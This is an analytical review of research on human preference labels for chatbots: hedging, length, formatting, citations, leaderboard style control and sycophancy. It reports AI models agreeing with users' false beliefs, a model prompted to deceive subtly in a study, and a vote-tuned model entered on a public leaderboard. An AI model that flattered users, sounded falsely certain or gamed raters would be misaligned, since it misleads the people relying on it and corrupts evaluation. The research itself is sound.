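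The figures also vary between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave a similar task to 45 bilingual speakers for each language they compared with English. People relied on emphatic replies 66 percent of the time in English, 55 percent in French, 62 percent in German and 79 percent in Japanese. In this task, they relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. The Japanese speakers also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, probably because Japanese speakers hedge so habitually that "I think" conveys less doubt. How much a hedge reduces reliance therefore depends partly on linguistic custom, and a developer can't assume that labels from English speakers would apply to other languages.

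### Punishing doubt without rewarding emphasis

Relying on an answer is not the same as preferring it, so Zhou and colleagues also looked at preference labels. They took four datasets that the OpenAssistant project had used to train a public reward model, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and searched the chosen and rejected texts for emphatic and hedged phrases. (One of the four is synthetic, so not all of these labels came from people.)

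Hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of chosen texts and 5.02 percent of rejected ones. Emphatic phrases were also less common in chosen texts (2.72 percent) than in rejected ones (2.95 percent), though they should have been more common if raters liked confidence for its own sake. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 8 percent less often than emphatic ones and 9 percent less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts 9 percent more often than emphatic ones.

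Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bias in these datasets is against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. That seems right but incomplete, because the plain texts beat the emphatic ones by about as much as they beat the hedged ones. Raters may prefer answers with no comment on their reliability, and hedged answers do worst because they also lose to emphatic ones.

The differences are small, and they don't show that the labels were wrong. The researchers did not check whether the hedged texts were as accurate or useful as the ones raters preferred. A model may well hedge more when it has little to say, so raters could have had good reasons to reject some of these texts.

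The reward model had a much stronger preference. When the researchers gave it questions about capitals with different openings to the reply, plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Putting these averages into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the following predictions:

- Plain beats emphatic about 96 percent of the time.
- Emphatic beats hedged about 94 percent of the time.
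- Plain beats hedged more than 99 percent of the time.

The comparison with the labels is loose because these were short replies to trivia questions, while the datasets contain many longer texts. But the order is the same, with plain statements ranked highest and hedges lowest. This order differs from the results of the Marvin task, where people treated plain and emphatic openings almost equally.

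This need not conflict with the finding by Hosking and colleagues that authoritative answers scored slightly better than ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues counted particular phrases, while Hosking's team changed the tone of whole answers. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model writing in the authoritative style began "Ah, sloe gin! A classic, delicious, and versatile drink". That opening is assertive but contains no claim of certainty, so a search for emphatic phrases would probably have counted it as plain.

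Both sets of results also show a larger effect from cautious wording than from authoritative wording. In the Hosking experiment, answers gained a little from sounding authoritative and lost more from sounding cautious. In spotting factual errors, the gap between crowdworkers and the authors rose from 16 points for ordinary answers to 22 for authoritative ones, a change well within the margin of error, but fell to 5 for cautious ones. So there is better evidence that cautious wording makes raters more alert than that extra confidence makes them less alert.

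If training mainly punishes doubt, a chatbot can become overconfident by dropping "I think" from answers it is unsure about, without adding phrases like "definitely" or "without question". A check that only counts emphatic phrases would miss this change, even though readers would go from relying on those answers less than half the time to relying on them almost always.

### When should a hedge count against an answer?

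Raters are sometimes right to mark a hedged answer down. In its cautious style, one of Hosking's models answered the sloe gin question with a disclaimer that it didn't know much about sloe gin, followed by instructions for making ordinary gin. Most people would rate that below a recipe for sloe gin. Part of the low score for cautious answers must come from replies like this one, which were less useful as well as less confident.

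A hedge can also be a good reason to distrust an answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this by turning the Marvin task into a game. Players gained a point if they relied on Marvin and it was right, lost a point if it was wrong, and scored nothing if they looked the answer up. Relying on Marvin therefore gained points on average only when it was more likely to be right than wrong. In one version, Marvin's emphatic answers were always right and its hedged ones always wrong. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99 percent of the emphatic answers and about 1 percent of the hedged ones.

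In another version, Marvin gave five emphatic but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players relied on wrong emphatic answers 73 percent of the time. Even after the wording became reliable again, their accuracy reached only 86 percent, compared with 98 percent for players who had seen five correct answers with needless hedges. Wrong emphatic answers therefore did more lasting harm to accuracy than needless hedges, at least over 50 rounds with 25 players in each group.

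Real chatbots fall somewhere between these versions. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to answer multiple-choice questions and say how sure they were. Emphatic answers were right 53 percent of the time and hedged ones 32 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Someone who knew nothing about the subject would therefore have been right to prefer emphatic answers, though almost half of them were wrong. Rathi and colleagues found a much weaker link between emphasis and accuracy in later models. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it was emphatic, and two Llama models showed no real difference. A rater who marked down hedged answers from those two would have penalized good and bad answers alike.

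But rating an answer is different from deciding whether to believe it. Suppose a rater who knows no astronomy compares two short answers about the hottest planet:

- "Venus" against "I think it's Venus". Preferring the plain answer is reasonable, since both are right and the hedge adds nothing.
- "Mercury" against "I think it's Mercury". Both are wrong, but the hedged answer is better because more readers would check it. If usefulness is the standard, choosing the plain one is a preference error.
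- "Mercury" against "I think it's Venus". Choosing the plain answer is a preference error by any standard of accuracy.

In all three comparisons, this rater sees one answer with a hedge and one without, and can't tell which comparison is which. A rater who habitually chose the unhedged answer would be right in the first comparison and wrong in the other two. Distrusting a hedged answer can therefore be sensible for a reader even when marking it down reinforces the wrong behavior in the chatbot.

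A hedge is useful only if it appears mostly on wrong answers and the reader can act on it, and neither is guaranteed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's suggestions, but no more accurate. In another study it describes, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

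Refusing to answer is the most extreme way to express doubt, and people liked it least. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. True answers averaged about 3.8, false answers 3.0 and a bare "I'm unable to answer that question" only 1.2. Giving a reason for refusing raised the average to 1.9 when only two of the 18 replies were refusals. With four refusals, the average was 1.4, which was not a clear improvement.

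People noticed some of the difference between true and false answers, rating the accuracy of true ones at about 3.9 and false ones at about 3.1. They still found a doubtful answer much more satisfying than none. Nahar and colleagues warn that if raters choose in the same way, RLHF could teach a chatbot to guess. In their example, a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 may suspect that "State College" is wrong and still prefer it to an admission of ignorance.

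The warning is plausible, though participants rated replies one at a time and never had to choose between a false answer and a refusal to the same question. On average, they were neutral about whether they would rather get some answer than none. People who had seen refusals also did not rate the system as a whole significantly worse than people who had seen none did. But preference labels record reactions to individual answers, so they would reflect the annoyance at each refusal but not the tolerance for a system that sometimes refuses.

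## Do longer, better formatted and more heavily cited answers win regardless of accuracy?

Answers that are longer or have more citations tend to win on public voting sites. The advantage is modest, and a short answer that is clearly better will usually still win. Some of the advantage may be deserved, because a longer answer can contain more of what the reader needed. Length, formatting and citations are easier to study than confidence, because a computer can count them in thousands of answers that people have voted on.

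### How style control works

In 2024, people wondered why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, suspected that presentation affected the rankings. *Does style matter?* describes how the group tested this with style control.

The site's ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula but gives a score to each model rather than to each answer. Style control adds four terms to the difference between two models' scores before the formula turns it into a probability:

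gap = (s_A − s_B) + c₁ × length + c₂ × headings + c₃ × lists + c₄ × bold

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores. The words "length", "headings" and so on stand for how much more of each feature A's answer has than B's, and each c is a coefficient that measures how much the feature is worth in votes. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count the tokens (words or pieces of words), headings, lists and bold passages in both answers.
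2. Turn each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B).
3. Rescale these differences so that the four features are comparable.
4. Find the model scores and coefficients that together make the recorded votes most probable.

The new model scores give an estimated ranking for answers of equal length and formatting.

The second step is there because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens have a relative difference of 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 have a difference of only 0.02. LMSYS calls the third step "normalize" and doesn't define it, but the usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, so that a typical difference counts as about one unit. This rescaling greatly affects how to read the results. Without it, an answer twice as long as the other would have a third of a unit of extra length. If the standard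 deviation were 0.25 (an invented figure), rescaling would make that 1.33 units.

With all four features in the regression, the coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are otherwise equal, one extra unit of length gives a model a win probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.249)), or about 56 percent. One extra unit of lists gives it less than 51 percent.

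Two newer projects used the same method. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena's separate tab for models that search the web, and found a length coefficient of 0.334, which corresponds to a 58 percent win rate. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature, and found a coefficient of 0.141, or a win rate of about 54 percent. If each team divided by the standard deviation in its own data, a unit of length differs from one set of votes to another, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

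Effects of this size decide close contests but rarely reverse clear ones. In the planets example, the correct Venus answer led by 1 point. At 0.25 points per unit, the Mercury essay would need four units of extra length to tie, and six to gain the 1.5 points it got from style in that example. But the coefficients are averages over all voters and prompts, and a voter who can't judge the facts may give length far more weight than one who can.

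### What the adjustment did to the ranking

A version of GPT-4o stayed in first place after the adjustment, but several other models moved many places. The table shows the overall ranks of five models before and after LMSYS controlled for length, for formatting, and for both.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
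| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS also said Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts. Several models can share a rank when their scores are close, so a fall of five places may reflect a fairly small change in score.

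LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting was secondary. The coefficients support this, but the ranks of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini moved more when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone than for length alone. This is partly because long answers tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because it included some of the effect of length. A model's rank also depends on how much its formatting differs from that of its rivals. The regression uses the relative difference between two answers, so one heading against none counts as much as ten against none. A model that adds a heading to nearly every answer therefore gets a large adjustment even if the coefficient is small.

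Voters' preference for these features seems to have persisted. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 and describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over that period. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes style control in the method for a rival ranking.

The site, now called Arena, still maintains a style-controlled ranking for text chat. When andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a 2026 Gemini model was missing from it, a maintainer updated the ranking by hand. But Arena stopped controlling for style in its ranking of models with web search in August 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that style had different effects in search and the team wanted to study them first. The log shows no change back by late October 2026, so a search model can apparently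 still gain rank by writing more.

In May 2026, the team used the same technique to correct for two biases unrelated to writing style. Some votes now come from ordinary chats that the site turns into a comparison partway through. In these chats, the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. The team added a term to the formula for each bias.

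### Do citations have to support the claim?

A citation is evidence of accuracy only if the linked page supports the claim, but it looks like evidence either way. In the 12,652 votes that Search Arena collected between March and May 2025, answers with more citations did better. The coefficient for citations was 0.209, which means an answer with a one-unit advantage would win about 55 percent of the time against an otherwise equal answer.

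Miroyan and colleagues then checked the citations in about 800 conversations against their sources. They had an AI model split each answer into claims, matched every claim with its link, and downloaded the linked pages. The model then judged whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant, and people checked a subset of these judgments. Finally, the team added the number of supporting, contradicting and irrelevant citations in each answer to the regression.

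Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Each corresponds to a win rate of about 57 percent for a one-unit increase, so an irrelevant citation was associated with nearly as many extra votes as a supporting one. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The team concludes that the presence of citations alone may influence users.

That is plausible, and it fits the behaviour of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. But an irrelevant citation doesn't make a claim false. Some of the links in this group led to loosely related pages, and some of the claims were inferences that went slightly beyond the source. An answer that makes many claims also tends to have more citations, both good and bad. The paper describes adding the three counts to the regression but doesn't mention controlling for length there, so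 voters may have rewarded fuller answers that happened to include some bad links.

SciArena's results suggest the opposite. Its 20,832 votes come from researchers, including an initial group of 102 who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. Zhao and colleagues used another AI model to sort the citations, but grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones.

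| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (grouped with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | −0.154 (grouped with irrelevant) |

SciArena's voters favoured answers with correct citations and marked down those with bad ones, while the number of citations made almost no difference. The obvious explanation is that the voters were researchers, who may recognise a cited paper and know that it doesn't show what the answer claims. Someone looking up an unfamiliar subject would have to open the link. The researchers were also unusually consistent. A second expert agreed with the first 82 percent of the time, and experts who judged the same pairs again after at least two weeks repeated their choice 94 percent of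 the time. On Search Arena, experts agreed with the original voters on 68 percent of a small sample, excluding ties.

The task differed too, in ways that could produce much of the contrast even with identical raters:

- Citations are central to a question about scientific literature, so people asking one have more reason to look at them.
- Both models on SciArena received the same 30 passages from papers. On Search Arena, the models did their own searching, so a longer list of sources could be a sign of better research. One model won 64 percent of its contests when it retrieved more material and 58 percent when it retrieved less.
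- SciArena told its models to write plain text and used another model to remove leftover formatting, so layout had little chance to affect the votes.

Grouping irrelevant and contradicting citations together also makes the comparison less direct. The combined coefficient could be negative even if researchers didn't mind irrelevant citations, as long as they strongly disliked contradicting ones.

Expertise probably explains some of the difference in length effects as well. On Search Arena, the length coefficient fell to 0.156 for simple factual lookups, close to SciArena's 0.141. But SciArena's users mostly ask for explanations of concepts or surveys of a field, where length should help more than in a lookup. Zhao and colleagues take SciArena's low coefficient as a sign of less length bias and more reliable votes. They may be right, but if SciArena's answers were more uniform in length, one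 unit of length difference would represent fewer words, and the coefficient would be lower even if voters preferred longer answers just as strongly. Having the same people vote in both arenas would better test the effect of expertise.

### When programmers could check the answers

Arena votes don't record whether an answer was correct, so these regressions can't show how often a long answer won despite being wrong. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) checked for errors in ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence, using the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources.

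In the 2024 version of the paper, 52 percent of the ChatGPT answers contained incorrect information, and 77 percent contained something repetitive, irrelevant or unnecessary. The answers came from the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The researchers gave both sets the same fonts and code formatting. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but couldn't use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five of eight questions, which produced 56 pairs of ratings.

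The programmers preferred the human answer 65 percent of the time and ChatGPT's 35 percent. They also rated the human answers as more correct, concise and useful. ChatGPT was the wordier source but lost overall, and most of the programmers named correctness as a main reason for their choices.

The raters overlooked the misinformation in incorrect answers 39 percent of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35 percent of pairs, and 77 percent of those preferred answers were wrong, so they chose a wrong ChatGPT answer in about 27 percent of all pairs. If the accepted human answers were right, the raters chose the less accurate answer in all of these cases. That rate is within the range of a fifth to a third found in the better studies of how often raters choose the worse answer, even though these raters had tools for checking.

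The 77 percent figure partly reflects which questions the researchers picked. ChatGPT had answered five of them wrong and three right, so someone who ignored correctness when choosing a ChatGPT answer would have chosen a wrong one about 63 percent of the time. Participants chose ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 63 and 77 percent could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that ChatGPT's correct answers won more often than its incorrect ones.

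When the researchers asked participants why they had missed errors, seven of the twelve said that the explanations seemed logical and insightful, or that the solutions were thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, yet the researchers found no significant link between missing errors and familiarity with the topic. This is only weak evidence against the idea that expertise explains SciArena's results, because participants rated their own familiarity and a sample this small could reveal only a strong link.

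In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, the study also found that ChatGPT used about 10 percent fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", than the human writers did, but not significantly more words expressing certainty. ChatGPT's answers could therefore have benefited both from being thorough and from the dislike of hedging that Zhou and colleagues found. The study can't separate the two effects.

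### Is it the length or the information?

The regression would produce a positive coefficient for length even if voters cared only about content, as long as longer answers usually had more useful content. In that case, none of the votes behind the coefficient would be errors. LMSYS raises this problem itself, using the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is longer and also more likely to be right.

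The regression gives each model its own score, so the length coefficient doesn't simply reflect better models writing longer answers. But a model may also write more when it knows more about a question, which a single score per model can't account for. In that case, controlling for length removes credit that the answer deserved. Correcting a reward model for length could do the same.

On Search Arena, the coefficient for answer length was less than half as large for factual lookups as it was overall. Lookups need only a short answer, so this suggests that a good part of the length effect comes from voters wanting more information. If they just liked length, extra words should help about as much in lookups as elsewhere. The coefficient for lookups was still positive, which may be because the extra words add useful context or because voters trust longer answers more.

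Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens and the human answers 214. Among the ChatGPT answers that weren't concise, 46 percent repeated information, 33 percent included unnecessary information such as long definitions, and 22 percent included irrelevant material. Participants seem to have noticed the padding, since they rated the human answers as more concise. They rated the two sources about equally comprehensive, so the extra words didn't make ChatGPT's answers seem more complete.

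In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the texts raters chose are only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report averages of about 956 characters for chosen texts and 940 for rejected ones, a difference of fewer than three words. Giving a reward model length as an extra input raised its accuracy in predicting raters' choices only from 72 to 75 percent.

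The workers may have cared about length more than this average gap suggests, because the gap also depends on the replies they had to choose from. If both replies in most pairs were about equally long, even raters with a strong preference for length would produce a small gap. The dataset also mixes two kinds of task. Workers might prefer detailed replies when someone asks for help and brief refusals when a request is dangerous, and these preferences would partly cancel out. The character counts probably include the earlier conversation, which both texts share, so the relative difference between the final replies is larger than the counts suggest. Even so, HH-RLHF is poor evidence for a large length bias in human labels.

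Models can also be too close in accuracy for it to decide the votes. Miroyan and colleagues tested ten search models on 500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. All ten answered between 89 and 93 percent correctly, yet their win rates on Search Arena ranged from 29 to 67 percent. The search version of GPT-4o-mini scored 91.2 percent and won 29 percent of its contests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6 percent and won 67 percent. The gap in win rates was about as wide when the team counted only prompts that asked for facts or a synthesis of information.

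The models were about equally accurate on short questions, so something other than that accuracy separated them. This doesn't show that voters ignored accuracy, since they had little difference to notice, and they may also have asked harder questions on which the models did differ. When the team controlled for length, number of citations and type of source all at once, the models' scores moved closer together, especially among models from the same company. Style could explain this, but so could quality, since the researchers note that citations may go along with factual accuracy and coverage.

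An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could write a longer version of an answer that adds no information, then randomly show voters either version against the same competing answer. A third version could add useful information without adding length. In 2024, LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials of length and formatting, but Arena's later work on tone again relied on observed votes. Miroyan and colleagues also describe their results as purely correlational.

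### Is liking style a mistake?

LMSYS argued that people's preferences depend on how a model says something as well as what it says, and never claimed that votes for style were errors. Its post compares two imaginary models, one accurate but terse and the other weaker on substance but detailed and attractively laid out, and concludes that neither is better in every respect. LMSYS also concedes that deciding which features to treat as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation, so it published rankings both with and without an adjustment for style.

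Keeping the preference for formatting in a ranking seems sensible for a guide to chatbots. Someone following a recipe has a good reason to prefer a numbered list to a dense paragraph, and a ranking that removed this preference would be less useful to them. Keeping it is less helpful to someone who chose the Mercury essay because they like headings.

Style control deducts the same credit from a numbered recipe as from a well-organised wrong answer, because its formula doesn't include accuracy. A terse wrong answer gains from the adjustment. The style-controlled ranking is therefore not a ranking by accuracy, though it can be a better guide to quality than the unadjusted ranking if style is the main thing inflating a model's score.

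### A model tuned for votes

Developers have reason to care about small effects, because training can make a model's answers longer or friendlier in every contest. In April 2025, Meta entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on the site. After people questioned the model's results, the site released more than 2,000 of its contests for the public to inspect. The site said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also said it would add the version of Maverick that Meta had published on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that it was tightening its policies.

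The statement doesn't name the traits that Meta had tuned, but Arena's work on tone gives some idea of them. Arena expanded style control to also account for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which an AI model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With this change, the experimental Maverick model and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

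Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54 percent of the time, possibly because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These win rates are unadjusted, so cheerful answers may win partly because the models that write them are better in other ways.

None of this shows that Maverick's answers were less accurate than its rivals'. It does show that a company could enter a model tuned to win votes under nearly the same name as the different model it released to the public. It also shows a weakness of style control, which adjusts only for the features it counts. The 2024 version counted headings and bold text but not emojis or enthusiasm, so a model could gain votes through emojis and an enthusiastic tone without any adjustment to its score.

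## Do raters favour answers that agree with the user or ask less of them?

Raters favour answers that agree with the user, but usually only slightly, and often because the user is right. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness, so a chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees that Mercury is the hottest planet, but not if it correctly agrees that Venus is. Some evidence also suggests that people rate a chatbot lower when it makes them work harder, even if their work gets better.

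### Agreement in the HH-RLHF labels

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first detailed evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature was scored 1 or −1 depending on which answer ranked higher on it, or 0 if the two were about equal. They then fitted a regression like the one behind style control, with these features in place of length and formatting.

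Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 points, so an answer with only one advantage would win at most about 56 percent of the time. Together, the features predicted 71 percent of choices in new pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data, so these features probably cover most of what such a model would learn.

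The exact ranking of the features is less certain. Agreement stayed near the top when the researchers left out parts of the data or some of the features, but in some of these analyses an authoritative tone predicted choices better.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user says they hate mushrooms, a recipe without mushrooms better matches their preferences, and a rater who chooses it has made no mistake. The same goes for an answer that confirms a correct belief. The regression adjusts for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it. The analysis therefore shows that raters favoured agreement, but not how much of that agreement was unwarranted.

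### Persuasive answers to other people's misconceptions

For their second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 claims that they had reason to think were false, such as "if you read books in the dark, you will go blind". Almost half came from an existing test of truthfulness and a podcast about bad health advice. GPT-4 wrote the others, and one of the researchers checked them.

For each misconception, a user states the belief and asks for a comment. One answer explains why the belief is wrong, and the other agrees with it. To make the agreeing answer as convincing as they could, the team told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They don't describe doing the same for the truthful answers, so the false ones had an advantage they wouldn't usually have in preference data.

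Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons. They saw the prompt and both answers and had to say which was better, without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

The raters were not the users who had stated the misconceptions. An answer that told the user "you're right" didn't flatter the rater, so flattery can't explain these mistakes. More likely, the false answers were convincing and the raters didn't know enough to recognise them as false. Some raters may also have believed the misconception already, since many of the claims are widespread. The false answer would then have agreed with them too, but they still weren't choosing it for its praise.

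The decline on harder items is difficult to interpret, because the researchers measured difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, a 2023 model, assigned to each claim being true. It gave 76 percent of the claims less than a 1 percent chance, so most of the eight difficulty levels contain claims it rated almost certainly false. The hardest level includes some debatable claims, such as that diets are worse now because of processed and junk food. The researchers acknowledge that a few of their misconceptions may be true. If those are mostly in the harder levels, some of the raters' apparent errors there were correct answers.

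The reward model used to train Claude 2, which learned from both human and AI labels, made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive false answer above the detailed correction 45 percent of the time. When the correction was only a line such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the false answer higher 95 percent of the time. The 95 percent figure is weak evidence of sycophancy, because a one-line denial is a poor answer even when it is true.

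Human labels also cannot be the only cause of sycophancy, because Claude 2 already praised work that the user claimed to like, and repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, before reinforcement learning began. It became more likely to do both during that stage. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistake less often.

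### Was the agreement warranted?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user. They used an AI model to judge whether the user's claim in each conversation was valid and to rate how far each answer went along with it, on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit approval. They counted an answer as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. On 299 test items, the model's judgements matched the majority of three human judges 92 percent of the time.

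They applied this to about 42,000 conversations in which the user made at least one claim. The conversations came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, people from five countries chose among four answers. Each row of the table gives a share of all the pairs in a dataset.

| What the pair looked like | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
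| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the rejected answer agreed inappropriately | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Only the preferred answer strongly challenged a valid claim | 5.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Only the rejected answer strongly challenged a valid claim | 8.5% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

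Preferred answers were more agreeable on balance, by about 11 points in HH-RLHF, 9 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The differences in inappropriate agreement were smaller, at roughly 2, 2 and 0 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human labels teach models to flatter because raters generally like agreement.

The labels don't show a general taste for flattery, but the small differences make raters look better than they were. In at least 80 percent of pairs, both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, so raters couldn't choose between them on that basis. When only one did, raters preferred it 58 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 percent in Chatbot Arena and 50 percent in Community Alignment. Those choices make up 7 to 11 percent of the pairs in each dataset, and all of them were preference errors if accuracy is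 the standard and the other answer was otherwise sound.

These percentages don't isolate the effect of agreement, because the answer that agreed with the user may also have been clearer or more complete. Random mistakes by the AI grader would also make any real preference look smaller than it is.

The last two rows of the table help show whether raters noticed who was right. When only one answer strongly challenged a valid claim, Chatbot Arena's voters rejected that answer 74 percent of the time. They were much better at rejecting unfair criticism than undeserved approval. In HH-RLHF, raters rejected the unfair challenge 59 percent of the time and chose the undeserved approval 58 percent of the time, roughly as expected if they favoured agreement whether or not the user was right. The comparison is rough because a strong challenge is easier to notice than a failure to object.

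The type of claim also made a large difference. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the preferred answer was more agreeable by 23 points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, but less agreeable by 2 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's figure may be higher because its voters wrote the claims themselves, so an answer that sided with the user in a quarrel also sided with the rater. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were playing the part of a user. When Chatbot Arena's users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, they preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points.

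Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may have good reasons to reward agreement, but a model trained on their labels may still learn that agreement itself is rewarded. They didn't test this by training a model on the labels.

### When the user does the rating

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied how people react when a chatbot disagrees with their own views. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. They told one version to put accuracy above agreement, stay respectful and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. They told another to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

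The researchers had already tested all four versions on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The accurate version ended up right 82 percent of the time, the ordinary one 60 percent, the mildly sycophantic one 45 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 percent. Without the pressure, all four did about equally well on a general knowledge test.

People liked the accurate version least. On a five-point scale, they rated it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Their satisfaction with it averaged 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, which they also trusted more. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. People seem to have marked down disagreement without rewarding extra flattery, much as raters marked down hedging without clearly rewarding emphasis. However, the ordinary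 version was already so agreeable that there was little room to improve on it.

None of these low ratings was clearly a mistake. Researchers can't look up whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and each person rated one assistant instead of comparing two. The accurate version may also have sounded colder. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone.

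In a second study, 198 people wrote complaint emails and revised them with feedback from one of the same four versions. The emails improved by similar amounts with each version, and their final quality didn't differ detectably, even though people who had the accurate version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one. So although the accurate version was much harder to talk out of a correct answer, there is no evidence that it was more useful for this task.

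### A writing assistant that asked for more effort

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of people giving lower ratings to an assistant that helped them more. The Microsoft Research team had 297 people each write two workplace briefs with an AI assistant, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work at a client company.

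For the first brief, about half the participants had an ordinary chat window next to their document. The others had an assistant that responded to their first request by opening two panels, one after the other, before it wrote a draft. In the first, it asked who would read the brief, what it should say and what the reader should do afterwards. In the second, it offered choices about the analysis, the structure and the problems to consider. For the second brief, everyone had the ordinary chat window.

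| Measure | With panels for the first brief | Ordinary chat throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the AI, after the first brief (1 to 5) | 4.40 | 4.77 |
| Feeling of control, after the first brief (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 4.09 |
| Mental workload, first brief (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Time spent on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time spent on the second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
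| Recalled the first topic three days later | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled the second topic three days later | 54% | 38% |

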